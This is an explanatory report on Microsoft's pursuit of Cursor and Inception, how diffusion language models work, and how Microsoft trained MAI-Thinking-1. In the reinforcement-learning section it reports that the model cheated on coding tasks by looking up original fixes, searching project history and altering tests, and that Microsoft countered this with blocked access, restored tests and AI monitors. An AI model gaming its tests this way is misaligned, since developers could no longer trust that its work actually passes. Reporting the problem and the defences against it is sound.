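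The regulatory explanation is still the best supported, because three people gave it to Reuters and Cursor did overlap with Copilot. Microsoft might also prefer this explanation, since being stopped by the law is less embarrassing than losing an auction. The legal risk and the price probably reinforced each other. Cursor could raise money from investors without a long review, so Microsoft might have had to offer extra to compensate for the chance that the deal would fail. Microsoft also had more to lose from a failed deal at $60 billion than at Cursor's early 2025 valuation of $2.5 billion.

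### SpaceX's $60 billion option

SpaceX and Cursor signed two contracts on 19 April. The first, a call option, gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor at a fixed price. Under the second, SpaceX would supply computing power, and the companies would work together on improving Grok and possibly on new models. Nordqvist reports that Cursor contributed staff, datasets, prompts and code.

In its announcement, SpaceX gave itself two choices: buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or pay $10 billion "for our work together". Many later reports called the second sum a breakup fee, among them The Next Web and Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026). Most of it was something else. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, divides the $10 billion into two payments:

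| Payment to Cursor | Amount | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Termination fee | $1.5 billion | Option agreement |
| Deferred services fee | $8.5 billion | Compute agreement |

Only the $1.5 billion was formally a breakup fee. It was a fairly ordinary 2.5% of the purchase price, while a $10 billion fee would have been nearly 17%. However, both payments were due if SpaceX gave up the option or if Cursor ended the agreement over a serious breach by SpaceX, so the services fee worked much like a breakup fee even though it paid for work. Since walking away would have cost SpaceX $10 billion, completing the purchase cost it only $50 billion more, about the valuation in Cursor's planned funding round.

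The arrangement also protected Cursor. If SpaceX had decided against the purchase, Cursor would have stayed independent and received more than three times the cash it held in January. Granda expected SpaceX to decide once it saw whether their joint training produced a model that could compete with Codex and Claude Code. But SpaceX exercised the option less than two months after signing it, before the companies had released a joint model.

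### What happened to Cursor

SpaceX announced on 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, that it was using its option to buy Cursor. *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), from Cursor's law firm Kirkland & Ellis, confirms this. Because SpaceX chose to buy the startup, it never owed the $10 billion that was the alternative.

The purchase took effect on 14 August, after regulators approved it, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. SpaceX paid in shares but fixed the price in dollars, so the number of shares depended on their average price over the seven trading days before closing. At the mid-June share price, $60 billion would have bought about 312 million shares. SpaceX allocated 391 million, excluding staff options and shares that employees had not yet earned. The share price had evidently fallen by at least a fifth,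 so SpaceX's other shareholders gave up a larger part of the company, about 3% in all.

Some Cursor employees who held shares had signed "revest" agreements with SpaceX before the merger. According to Benzinga, companies often use these agreements to keep important employees by requiring them to stay to earn part of their payout again. The agreements suggest that SpaceX valued the team as well as the product.

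Cursor and SpaceX released their first joint model, Grok 4.6, on 12 August, two days before the purchase closed. Cursor said SpaceX's computing should let it build stronger models that cost less to run, but neither company forecast the savings. Cursor was still expanding and bought another company the day before it joined SpaceX, The Next Web reported.

When the deal closed, SpaceX had not said whether Cursor would keep its name, its prices or its managers. The companies also had not said whether users would keep the same access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If SpaceX restricts that access to promote Grok, some developers will probably look for another editor, and VS Code with Copilot would be among the easiest to switch to.

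## Inception and its diffusion language models

Inception is much smaller than Cursor, and its main product is its own language model. Its founders are the professors Stefano Ermon of Stanford, Aditya Grover of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Volodymyr Kuleshov of Cornell, according to IT之家's *消息称英伟达将豪掷逾5亿美元，收购“比ChatGPT更快的AI”公司Inception* (2026). Inception said when it raised money that Ermon, the chief executive, helped invent the diffusion methods behind image and video generators such as Midjourney and OpenAI's Sora. The company's Mercury models apply a similar method to text.

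The venture firm Menlo Ventures led the $50 million round that M12 joined in November 2025. Ermon's announcement, *The Next Step for dLLMs*, names the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Andrej Karpathy among the other backers, and The Decoder also lists Nvidia. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore both had a small stake in Inception before reports that either might buy it.

The price of more than $1 billion that Inception was reportedly seeking in May 2026, while both Microsoft and SpaceX courted it, was at least 20 times the money it had raised six months earlier. (Some reposts of the story give $10 billion, which Reuters did not report.)

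### How a standard model writes

Almost all well-known language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token after another. To choose a token, the computer runs the whole text so far through the model once. This is a pass. It then adds the new token to the text and runs another pass to choose the next one. The model treats the probability of a text with N tokens as a product:

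p(text) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | all earlier tokens)

Here x₁ is the first token, and p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, which can't run at the same time because each needs the result of the one before. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), this is fast enough for short replies but slow for long ones.

Training doesn't have this problem because the developer already has the complete text, so the model can practise predicting every token in a single pass. Menlo Ventures' *From the Lab to the Frontier* describes how Kuleshov compares diffusion to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer replaced older designs because it made training parallel, and he expects diffusion to do the same for writing.

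### How a diffusion model learns and writes

A diffusion model learns to repair damaged text. In the most common version, masked diffusion, the damage consists of blanks. The developer takes a passage, picks a random number *t* between 0 and 1, and blanks out each token with probability *t*. The model sees the damaged copy and predicts all the missing tokens at once. The training loss, the number that training tries to make small, is:

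Loss(θ) = −E [ (1/t) × Σᵢ 1(zᵢ = m) × log p(xᵢ | z; θ) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- xᵢ is the token at position *i* in the original passage, and Σᵢ adds up the terms for all positions.
- z is the damaged copy, zᵢ is its token at position *i*, and m is the blank.
- 1(zᵢ = m) equals 1 if position *i* is blank and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no credit for tokens it can already see.
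- p(xᵢ | z; θ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after reading the whole damaged copy, including the words after the blank.
- E is the average over many passages, values of *t* and random choices of blanks.

Suppose a passage has four tokens, *t* is 0.5 and two tokens become blanks. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (1/0.5) × (0.69 + 1.39) = 4.16. If it gives both a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.42. The factor 1/*t* corrects for the number of blanks. When *t* is 0.1, only about a tenth of the tokens contribute to the sum, so without this factor passages with few blanks would hardly count.

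Google's BERT, a 2018 model for analysing text, also learned by filling in blanks, but its developers hid about 15% of the tokens each time. A diffusion model is trained on text with every level of damage, up to an entirely blank passage, so it can write from nothing. Inception has not published its full training recipe. Its 2025 technical paper, *Mercury*, gives a general form of the loss that does not specify the type of damage. Some diffusion models, for example, replace tokens with random ones instead of blanks.

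To write, the computer starts with a row of blanks after the user's request. On each pass the model predicts every blank, and the computer keeps the predictions in which the model has the most confidence and blanks out the rest again. An invented example with eight tokens might go like this:

| Pass | Draft |
|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | The □ opens □ □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | The shop opens at □ on □ □ |
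| 3 | The shop opens at nine on Monday mornings |

The model could fill all eight blanks in one pass, but it would make mistakes because it predicts each blank separately. Suppose the next two words should be either "Hong Kong" or "San Diego", with equal probability. The model gives "Hong" and "San" 50% each for the first blank, and "Kong" and "Diego" 50% each for the second. If the computer picks both words in the same pass, half the time it gets "Hong Diego" or "San Kong". If it picks the first word and runs another pass, the model can use that word to predict the second and will complete the name correctly. Fewer passes make the model faster but cause more mistakes of this kind.

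The simplest diffusion language models never change a token once they have kept it. Others can replace earlier choices, and Inception listed built-in error correction among the abilities it was working towards. An autoregressive model can't change what it has already written, although it can write a correction afterwards.

### Speed for one user and for many

Many diffusion models generate long answers in blocks, finishing each block before starting the next. A 1,000-token answer might consist of 20 blocks of 50 tokens. If each block takes 10 passes, the answer takes 200 passes, compared with 1,000 for an autoregressive model. If every pass takes the same time, the diffusion model is five times as fast.

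But the diffusion model also does more arithmetic. Each of its passes processes 50 tokens, so the whole answer takes 200 × 50 = 10,000 token calculations, ten times as many as the autoregressive model. For a single user this hardly matters, because the chip spends most of each pass fetching the model's parameters from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. With many users, the extra arithmetic can cancel the diffusion model's advantage.

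On a modern chip, fetching the parameters of a model with 10 billion one-byte parameters takes roughly 3 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes roughly 0.02 milliseconds. The chip does both at once, so a pass lasts as long as the slower of the two. An autoregressive model handles one token per user in each pass, so it can serve up to 150 users in 3 milliseconds. The diffusion model handles 50 tokens per user, so arithmetic becomes the slower part with only four users.

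| Users at the same time | Time for 1,000 tokens, autoregressive | Time for 1,000 tokens, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 5 | 3 seconds | 1 second |
| 15 | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 60 | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |

With 60 users, each diffusion pass takes 60 × 50 × 0.02 = 60 milliseconds, and 200 passes take 12 seconds. This slightly understates diffusion's relative speed, because it leaves out the time the chip spends fetching stored data about each user's conversation, which an autoregressive model has to do on far more passes. The number of passes per block makes a bigger difference. If the diffusion model could finish a block in 2 passes instead of 10, it would serve all 60 users in 2.4 seconds and again be faster than the autoregressive model. Much of Inception's research problem is therefore to cut the number of passes without losing quality.

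This also weakens Kuleshov's comparison with the transformer. Before transformers, developers had no good way to use a chip fully when training on long texts, but companies that run autoregressive models already do so by processing many users' requests at once. Diffusion helps most when one person or AI agent is waiting for a long answer and the provider is willing to give up some of the chip's total output.

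Autoregressive models can also generate text faster through speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The speedup is smaller than the best figures for diffusion, but developers can add speculative decoding to an existing model. Neither method does much to speed up reading the input, which takes most of the time when a model reads a 50-page contract and gives a one-line answer.

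### How fast and how good Mercury is

Mercury is very fast. The best evidence is from 2025, when the *Mercury* paper reported measurements by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, on Nvidia's H100 chips. The smaller of two coding models, Mini, generated 1,109 tokens a second, and the larger, Small, generated 737. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Mini solved 88%, the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which ran at 59 tokens a second. Developers who compared suggestions from different models on the website Copilot Arena put Mini in a tie for second place on quality.

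Inception has since built much larger models that run at about the same speed. The figures for the last two models in this table come from Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* and Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*:

| Model | Release | Tokens a second | Price per million tokens, input and output | Models that Inception compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Coder Mini | February 2025 | 1,109 | $0.25 and $1.00 | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
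| Mercury 2.5 | September 2026 | 1,107 | $0.20 and $0.75 | GPT-5.6 Luna (Low), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Mercury 3 | October 2026 | 1,068 | $0.20 and $0.70 | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 |

Inception did not say how many users shared a chip in the two later measurements, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed would remain in a busy service. Mercury's advantage also depends on which model it is compared with. The Decoder put GPT-5, a much larger model, at 40 to 60 tokens a second, which made Mercury about 20 times as fast. Inception claims that Mercury 3 is four to eight times as fast as the small models in its own comparison, which puts them at roughly 130 to 270 tokens a second.

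Customers have reported large improvements in jobs where delays matter. Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, uses Mercury to shorten the records of long programming sessions so that another model can continue from them. Inception reports that this step now takes 27 seconds instead of about 150 and costs 90% less. OpenCall, whose AI agents answer telephone calls, said its typical response time fell from 0.4 seconds to under 0.2. Its slowest responses, which were a more serious problem in calls, fell from several minutes to one second. Inception chose which customers to quote, but its method should do well at both jobs.

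The evidence on quality is weaker. When Mercury 3 was released, Constantin noted that no outside group had yet published a test of it. The earlier Mercury 2 scored 33 on Artificial Analysis's general index, well below the leading models of the time, according to *Inception Labs* in the directory labindex.

Inception's comparisons of its Mercury models with Claude Haiku 4.5 are hard to reconcile. In November 2025, Ermon wrote that Mercury provided "higher quality than Claude 4.5 Haiku". The company then released Mercury 2 and, in September 2026, Mercury 2.5, which it rated 40% more intelligent than Mercury 2. Yet it described Mercury 2.5 as only comparable to Claude Haiku 4.5. Inception probably changed the tests, or the settings of the Claude model, between the two announcements, so a claim that Mercury beats a competitor depends heavily on how Inception measured it.

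TinyFish AI, an Inception customer, tested Mercury 3 on 50 navigation tasks on live websites. The model completed half of them, which TinyFish described as significantly more than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol managed. Inception did not publish GPT-6.1 Sol's score, and with only 50 tasks, the margin of error on Mercury 3's result is about 14 percentage points in each direction.

#### Price

Mercury's price advantage has shrunk. Ermon wrote in November 2025 that Mercury cost less than a quarter as much as Claude Haiku 4.5. By October 2026, other companies had cut their prices so far that Mercury 3 was cheaper only during a half-price launch offer. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, calculated that Mercury 3's launch price was the same as that of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 for input and 35% lower for output. At full price, it would therefore cost twice as much for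 input and about 30% more for output. Ermon told Hiner that Inception might be able to make the launch price permanent.

Prices are only a rough guide to costs, since a large company may sell a small model at a loss. But if diffusion were several times cheaper to run for ordinary customers, Inception should have been able to undercut Anthropic and OpenAI without a temporary discount.

### Whether diffusion works for the largest models

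AI researchers told Reuters that diffusion could be unpredictable and that nobody knew whether it would work for very large models. This mattered to Microsoft because it wanted a frontier model, and the largest of those had around 10 trillion parameters.

One concern is that diffusion models may take much more compute to train. An autoregressive model predicts the next token from the ones before it, while a masked diffusion model must learn to predict from almost any pattern of blanks, which is harder. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie et al., 2024) found that diffusion models improved with more compute at about the same rate as autoregressive ones, but needed roughly 16 times as much to reach the same loss. If that gap held at any size, a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations would grow to about 10²⁷, which would be expensive even for Microsoft. However, the experiments used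 small models, and a gap in training loss does not always produce an equally large gap on practical tasks.

The same research group trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch in early 2025. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size on many tests. LLaDA showed that a diffusion model could learn to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but it was tiny by frontier standards.

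LLaDA2.0, which a team at the Chinese company Ant Group published in December 2025, was much larger, at 100 billion parameters. It uses only a few billion of them on each token. The team avoided most of the training cost by converting an autoregressive model that Ant had already trained. They first trained it to fill in small blocks of text, then gradually increased the block size until the model handled whole passages at once, and finally went back to small blocks so that it would run efficiently.

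The converted model averaged 73.2 on a large collection of tests, against 73.6 for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. After further training for speed, it wrote 535 tokens a second, about twice as many as the autoregressive models in the comparison. LLaDA2.0 therefore shows that the method works at 100 billion parameters, though the speed gain is about two times rather than ten. Qwen3 scored slightly higher with less than a third as many parameters, so the results don't establish that a diffusion model makes good use of its size.

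Google also demonstrated a diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025 and reported a speed of 1,479 tokens a second, not counting a delay of almost a second before each answer. On coding tests the model roughly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small autoregressive model. On difficult science questions it got 40% right, while Flash-Lite got 57%. Hiner reports that Google released DiffusionGemma, which has 26 billion parameters, in June 2026. Google has far more compute than Inception, so its release of a diffusion model of this size suggests that it sees the method mainly as a way to make small models faster, though it may have larger experiments that it hasn't published.

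#### What Mercury 3 adds

Mercury 3 is the strongest evidence so far that diffusion models keep improving as they grow. In its announcement, Inception reports that the model has more than 40 times as many parameters as the first Mercury and scores about three times as high across a set of standard tests.

Inception keeps the number of parameters secret, and Hiner suspects that it is fairly small. The company's other statements give a rough range. In September it believed that Mercury 2.5 was the largest diffusion language model yet trained. If so, Mercury 2.5 had more parameters than LLaDA2.0, which has 100 billion, and Mercury 3 is larger still. For Mercury 3 to have 10 trillion, the first Mercury would have needed up to 250 billion, which is hard to believe of a model that ran at over 1,000 tokens a second on ordinary chips. Mercury 3 more likely has hundreds of billions of parameters.

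The factor of 40 refers to total parameters, so Mercury 3 may use only a small fraction of them on each token. This would help explain how the model could grow so much without slowing down. It would also mean its training compute grew by much less than 40 times for the same amount of text.

Inception's comparison does not include an autoregressive model trained on the same text with the same compute. Some of Mercury's improvement probably comes from better data and training methods, which also greatly improved small autoregressive models between February 2025 and October 2026. Inception has shown that a larger diffusion model can match the cheaper models of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has not shown that diffusion uses compute as efficiently as autoregression, which would decide whether the method is worth using for frontier models.

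Hiner thinks diffusion models could match traditional frontier models within a year. This seems optimistic, because Inception compares its best model with its competitors' cheapest ones, and those competitors are improving too.

### What Microsoft would have gained

Fast models would have been immediately useful to Microsoft. GitHub Copilot suggests code while a developer types, and agents in Microsoft's office software may call a model dozens of times for one task. If a task needs 30 calls in a row, the user waits two minutes at four seconds per call, but only half a minute at one second per call. But Microsoft did not have to buy Inception to get this speed. According to IT之家, Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's own marketplace for models, already offered Inception's Mercury. Microsoft could also have negotiated a licence to use Mercury in its products.

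Microsoft was also learning to build cheaper models itself. In November, it announced that its MAI Code 2 reached 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's performance at 40% of the cost, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite* (2026).

The research team was probably worth more to Microsoft than the models. Inception's founders had worked on diffusion for years, and its engineers had trained a series of commercial models on a very small budget by the standards of the large laboratories. Much of the basic method is public, partly through research from Kuleshov's group at Cornell, so Microsoft could have started its own diffusion project. But it would have had to work out how to train large diffusion models and run them efficiently, because Inception has mostly not published those techniques.

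Inception would have only partly helped Microsoft keep OpenAI's technology out of its new models and so avoid the contract's compute thresholds. Inception's founders developed their ideas at universities, but the company says its engineers include people from OpenAI and Microsoft, so there could still have been a dispute over where an idea came from.

Inception was a poor bet as a route to a frontier model by 2027. To use diffusion from the start, Microsoft would have had to spend a very large training budget on a method that nobody had tested at that size. It would have been safer to train a standard frontier model first and then convert it, as Ant did with LLaDA2.0. Inception's experts would then have made the model faster, but only after Microsoft had solved the harder problem of building it. Reuters' sources linked the 2027 goal to startup purchases in general and did not say that Microsoft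 expected Inception to provide the frontier model.

Microsoft could still reasonably have paid $1 billion, a small sum by its standards, for a good team and a chance that diffusion would prove important. But the researchers might have left, as John Langford later did, if they disagreed with Microsoft's preference for bigger models.

### Who owns Inception now

Microsoft's talks with Inception did not lead to an announced deal, and neither company has explained why. Microsoft may have found the price too high, or Inception may have preferred to stay independent until it had released Mercury 3.

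Inception's advanced talks with Nvidia, which The Information reported in November 2026, began before Jensen Huang left his post at the chipmaker, according to 星島日報. Nvidia wants the team to work on Nemotron, its family of open models, which it offers to businesses and governments as an alternative to closed ones. Several hundred people at Nvidia already work on Nemotron, and the company has spent tens of billions of dollars on it, including billions to obtain technology and researchers, 星島日報 reports. According to IT之家, all three of Inception's founders would probably join Nvidia, which might also apply diffusion to robots.

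Diffusion models do more arithmetic for each token, which gives Nvidia a reason to favor them because it sells the chips that do this arithmetic. The extra arithmetic is a disadvantage for Microsoft, which is short of computing capacity.

Nvidia and Inception had not settled the final terms by 20 November, so Inception still belonged to its founders, staff and investors, including Microsoft's fund M12. Neither company had commented publicly, and it was unclear whether Mercury would remain available as a separate product after a sale. If Nvidia completes the purchase, M12 will receive a share of the price, and Microsoft will have to look elsewhere for a diffusion team.

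## How Microsoft trains its own models

Microsoft was already training its own language model while it looked for startups. On 2 June 2026, less than three weeks after the Reuters story, it presented MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* describes it as the company's first reasoning model that did not start from or copy another developer's model.

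Microsoft AI's 109-page technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1: Building a Hill-Climbing Machine*, covers most of the training in detail, including some failed experiments. "Hill-climbing machine" is the division's name for a routine in which researchers try a change, measure whether it helps, keep it if it does, and start again from the improved version. If the routine works, the team can apply everything it learned on this model to a larger one, which may matter more for the 2027 target than how good the first model is.

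### A mixture of experts

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets the token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token by itself. Most of a model's parameters are in the feed-forward parts. In a mixture of experts, the developer replaces one large feed-forward part with many small ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token.

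MAI-Base-1, the model underneath MAI-Thinking-1, has 78 layers. Half of them have an ordinary feed-forward part and the other 39 have 512 experts each. When a token reaches an expert layer:

1. The router scores all 512 experts for that token and picks the best 8.
2. The software compresses the token from 6,656 numbers to 3,072, so that there is less to send, and passes it to the chips that hold those 8 experts.
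3. Each expert processes the token.
4. The software adds up the 8 results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and expands the total back to 6,656 numbers.

The model has 962 billion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion of them on each token. Microsoft's published dimensions imply that each expert has about 47 million parameters. With 512 experts in each of 39 layers, the experts together have about 940 billion. For each token, the model uses 8 experts per layer, which have about 15 billion parameters in total. It uses the other 20 billion or so on every token.

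This design lets a model store a lot of knowledge while doing little arithmetic per token. It doesn't save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At two bytes per parameter, the chips running MAI-Thinking-1 have to hold nearly 2 terabytes of parameters.

The router can also send too many tokens to the same few experts. The others then get little training, and the chips holding the busy experts slow down the rest. Microsoft's team found that this happened at the very start of training, when the attention part simply averages the tokens and gives the router nearly identical inputs. In one test, the busiest expert received about four times an even share of tokens. The team cut that peak to about 1.6 times by starting training with the attention part switched off and gradually phasing it in.

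### The training run

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 in Phoenix, Arizona, on Nvidia's GB200 chips:

| Phase | Tokens | Longest text it could read at once | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 30 trillion | 16,384 tokens | 8,192 |
| First extension | 3.4 trillion | 65,536 tokens | 8,192 |
| Second extension | 150 billion | 262,144 tokens | 4,096 |

Code made up about 55% of the text in all three phases. The team raised the share of science, engineering and mathematics from 21% in the main phase to 35% in the extensions to prepare the model for learning to reason. Good mathematical text is scarce, so the team used what it had more than five times on average. It used only about 6% of the general text it had collected in languages other than English.

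Much of the rest of the training data came from the web. Microsoft's crawler collected about 1.2 trillion pages. The team removed duplicates, spam and poor writing, and kept about 4.6 billion general pages in English. A startup could hardly have supplied a collection this large, so data was probably not what Microsoft most needed to buy.

The team also made its training exactly repeatable. If it runs the same software twice on the same chips with the same settings, it gets two models that are identical down to the last digit. This requires the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows them down, but repeatability makes faults much easier to find.

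#### How much compute it took

Only the parameters that work on a token count towards the rule of thumb for training compute:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

If all 962 billion parameters had worked on every token, the total would have been 28 times as large.

Microsoft AI published enough about the chips to check this figure. The 8,192 chips together performed about 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 20% of their theoretical maximum. The main phase lost 51 hours, a tenth of its length, to faults and slowdowns, so it must have lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. The 459 productive hours give 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, while the formula gives 6.2 × 10²⁴ for the same phase. The difference is about what one would expect, because the formula leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which add roughly 8% given the model's dimensions.

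The formula also leaves out several larger costs:

- **Repeated work.** The chips don't have enough memory to keep every intermediate result, so they throw some away and calculate them again.
- **Experiments.** The team trained several thousand small models to choose the mix of data, and a series of large ones to test designs.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Microsoft has not published the total for this stage. Its largest single job used 4,864 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips.

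The three-week run is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost another company to build the same model from nothing.

### Choosing a design

Trying every idea on a full-size model would be too expensive for any company, so Microsoft's researchers test each one on a "ladder" of models that share a design but differ in size. The smallest has 12 layers and uses 365 million parameters per token, and the largest has 78 layers and uses 35.6 billion. Most experiments use only the smaller models.

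Microsoft tracks its models' loss on text they have never seen, using nearly 40 private collections, such as its internal code and worked solutions that it paid experts to write. It prefers this to counting correct answers because measuring loss takes little compute and because a small model may know a fact but fail to follow the format of a test. Code counts for half of the combined score, so the process favours designs and data that make a model good at programming.

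As models on the ladder grow, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

L = A·C^(−α) + E

- L is the loss.
- C is the cost of training, in operations or in time.
- E is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove.
- A and α are numbers that the researchers choose to fit the curve to their results. α sets how quickly the loss falls.

To judge a new design, they train it and note its loss. They then use the curve to work out what the old design would have had to spend to reach the same loss:

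efficiency gain = cost for the old design ÷ cost for the new design

In an invented example, α is 0.1, E is 1.00, and the old design reaches a loss of 1.50, while a new design with the same budget reaches 1.48. The removable part of the loss has fallen from 0.50 to 0.48. The old design would need (0.50 ÷ 0.48)¹⁰ ≈ 1.5 times the budget to match that, so the efficiency gain is 1.5, although the loss fell by only 0.02.

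#### Experts in every layer

Many developers put experts in every layer. Microsoft's team compared this with its own design, in which only every second layer has them:

| Design | Efficiency gain by operations | Efficiency gain by time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in every second layer (the baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, including one that all tokens share | 1.03 | 0.82 |

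The three are nearly equal when compared by operations, with the last slightly ahead, but the baseline takes much less time. A score of 0.73 means the baseline reaches the same quality in 73% of the time, so putting experts in every layer would stretch a three-week run to more than four weeks. This is probably because chips have to exchange tokens at every expert layer and do less arithmetic while they wait.

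The result measured by time depends on Microsoft's own software. Speeding up the exchange of tokens could reverse it, so the team usually compares designs by number of operations first. The team ran this comparison only on models with up to 30 layers.

Adding experts also improved efficiency. Going from 256 experts per layer to 512 gave a gain of about 1.19, and going to 1,024 gave about 1.35. The team chose 512 because a model with more experts is harder to train and run.

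The final design was 1.69 times as efficient as the first version that Microsoft trained on GB200 chips, so it could match that version with about 59% of the compute. This gain is the best evidence that the routine works, and it reflects the kind of knowledge that a company would otherwise try to hire or buy.

### When small models mislead

The ladder depends on the assumption that what works for a small model also works for a large one, but Microsoft's researchers found an expensive exception.

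For an earlier generation of the model, the researchers prepared two mixes of training text. One was about half code, and the other had much more science and mathematics. As expected, small models trained on the science-heavy mix predicted scientific text better. The researchers then trained two large models, one on each mix, using 23 billion parameters per token and about 20 trillion tokens of text for each model. The science-heavy model predicted scientific text better at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it about halfway through training and stayed ahead.

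They traced the problem to two sources of scientific text that were well written but repetitive. These made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the other. They hypothesize that a small model learned a lot from the two sources, but that a large model soon learned everything in them and gained nothing from further training on them.

By the same rule of thumb, training those two models took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations, almost 80% of what the final model took. Microsoft could pay for that, but Ai2 or a startup with $50 million could not have. Researchers who have only trained small models may have good instincts that fail at a larger size, and they can only find out by training a large model.

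The team responded by testing promising mixes at several sizes and considering the trend across sizes as well as the score. It also decided to use no source more than eight times. In the final check, which used 2.8 times the compute of the earlier tests, the best mix still ranked first. But the model Microsoft wants by 2027 will presumably be far larger, and other rankings may change as models grow.

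### Reinforcement learning

After training on 33.55 trillion tokens, MAI-Base-1 could continue a text but did not reliably answer questions or solve long problems. Microsoft trained it to do both with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

For each problem, the model writes up to 128 answers. A program or another AI model gives each answer a reward R, and the software compares it with the rest of the group:

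advantage = (R − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that 32 of the 128 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The software then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong answers. Each right answer has a strong effect because right answers were rare in this group.

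If all the answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. To avoid wasting computing time on such problems, the software first collects 16 answers to each problem and drops it if fewer than 5% or more than 80% are right.

The software also limits how far the model can move in one update. Once a token in a good answer becomes 2.5 times as likely as it was when the model wrote it, the software stops raising its probability. If the model becomes too predictable to find new approaches, the software raises the limit to as much as 5 times.

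Most developers begin this stage by showing the model examples of good reasoning, but Microsoft's model had seen none. The team only asked it to think before answering. Microsoft AI illustrates how the model changed with a competition problem that asks for the sum of three numbers. An early version guessed at numbers that appeared in the question and answered 704. A later version worked out four candidates, checked each one, discarded the one that broke a condition and correctly answered 240.

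Training sometimes collapsed. One set of programs wrote the answers and another updated the model, and tiny differences in their arithmetic built up over thousands of steps until the model stopped working. The team could not always go back to an earlier copy, because the damage had often begun long before anyone noticed. Instead, it took about a million good answers from before the collapse, trained a fresh copy of the base model on them, and continued from there. It used the same method to move what the model had learned to a newer base model.

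#### Three specialists

Microsoft trained three separate models in this way, so that three groups could work at the same time:

| Specialist | What it practised on | How it earned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | More than 5 million problems, and 160,000 from programming contests | The right final answer, or code that passes tests |
| Coding agents and tools | Repairs to real software, and over 130,000 artificial office tasks such as booking travel | Passing hidden tests, or leaving a database in the right state |
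| Helpfulness and safety | Requests from paid writers, users of Copilot and AI models | A model of human preferences, AI judges and fixed rules |

The repairs came from public code on GitHub. The team started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposals to change a program. About 4.9 million of them fixed a documented problem and came with tests. AI agents tried to rebuild the software as it had been before each fix, and about 266,000 cases passed all the checks. The model had to make the repair itself and pass tests it could not see.

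It also learned to cheat by looking up the original fix on the internet, searching the project's history for it, or altering the tests. The team blocked internet access where it could, deleted later history and restored the test files before grading. The team concluded that some ways of cheating were still hard to prevent, and used AI models to watch for them. Microsoft AI does not say how often the model cheated before or after these measures.

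Helpfulness is harder to score because no program can check it. The team trained a preference model on human ratings, but its scores were a poor measure of safety. In one audit, it gave a middling score or better to 88% of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy. Adding up the scores would therefore have taught the model being trained that polish can make up for danger. The team instead gave any answer that broke the policy the lowest possible reward, however good it was otherwise.

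To merge the three specialists, the team collected their best answers and trained one new model to imitate them. Science and programming made up 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because those answers are long. A short final round of reinforcement learning improved the model's safety and style. The researchers had to include some mathematics and code in that round, because otherwise the model slowly got worse at both. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes how Microsoft has since used similar training to specialise a smaller model for its own products.

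### Why Microsoft refused to use distillation

Microsoft could have distilled OpenAI's excellent models, which it had the right to use in its own work. In distillation, a developer sends problems to a strong model, collects its answers and trains a new model to reproduce them. The new model learns to reason in days, without the long early period when it solves hardly any problems and earns few rewards.

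Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* acknowledges that distillation is faster but argues that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". It says a distilled model is "fundamentally tied to the design choices of its teacher" and adapts badly to new situations. Microsoft AI also argues that a company must know what went into a model to understand and improve it.

The claim about adapting is plausible, but Microsoft has published no experiment that tests it, such as a comparison of the same base model trained with and without distillation. On tests of instruction following, MAI-Thinking-1 scored much higher than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one, 69% against 50%, and slightly lower on two others.

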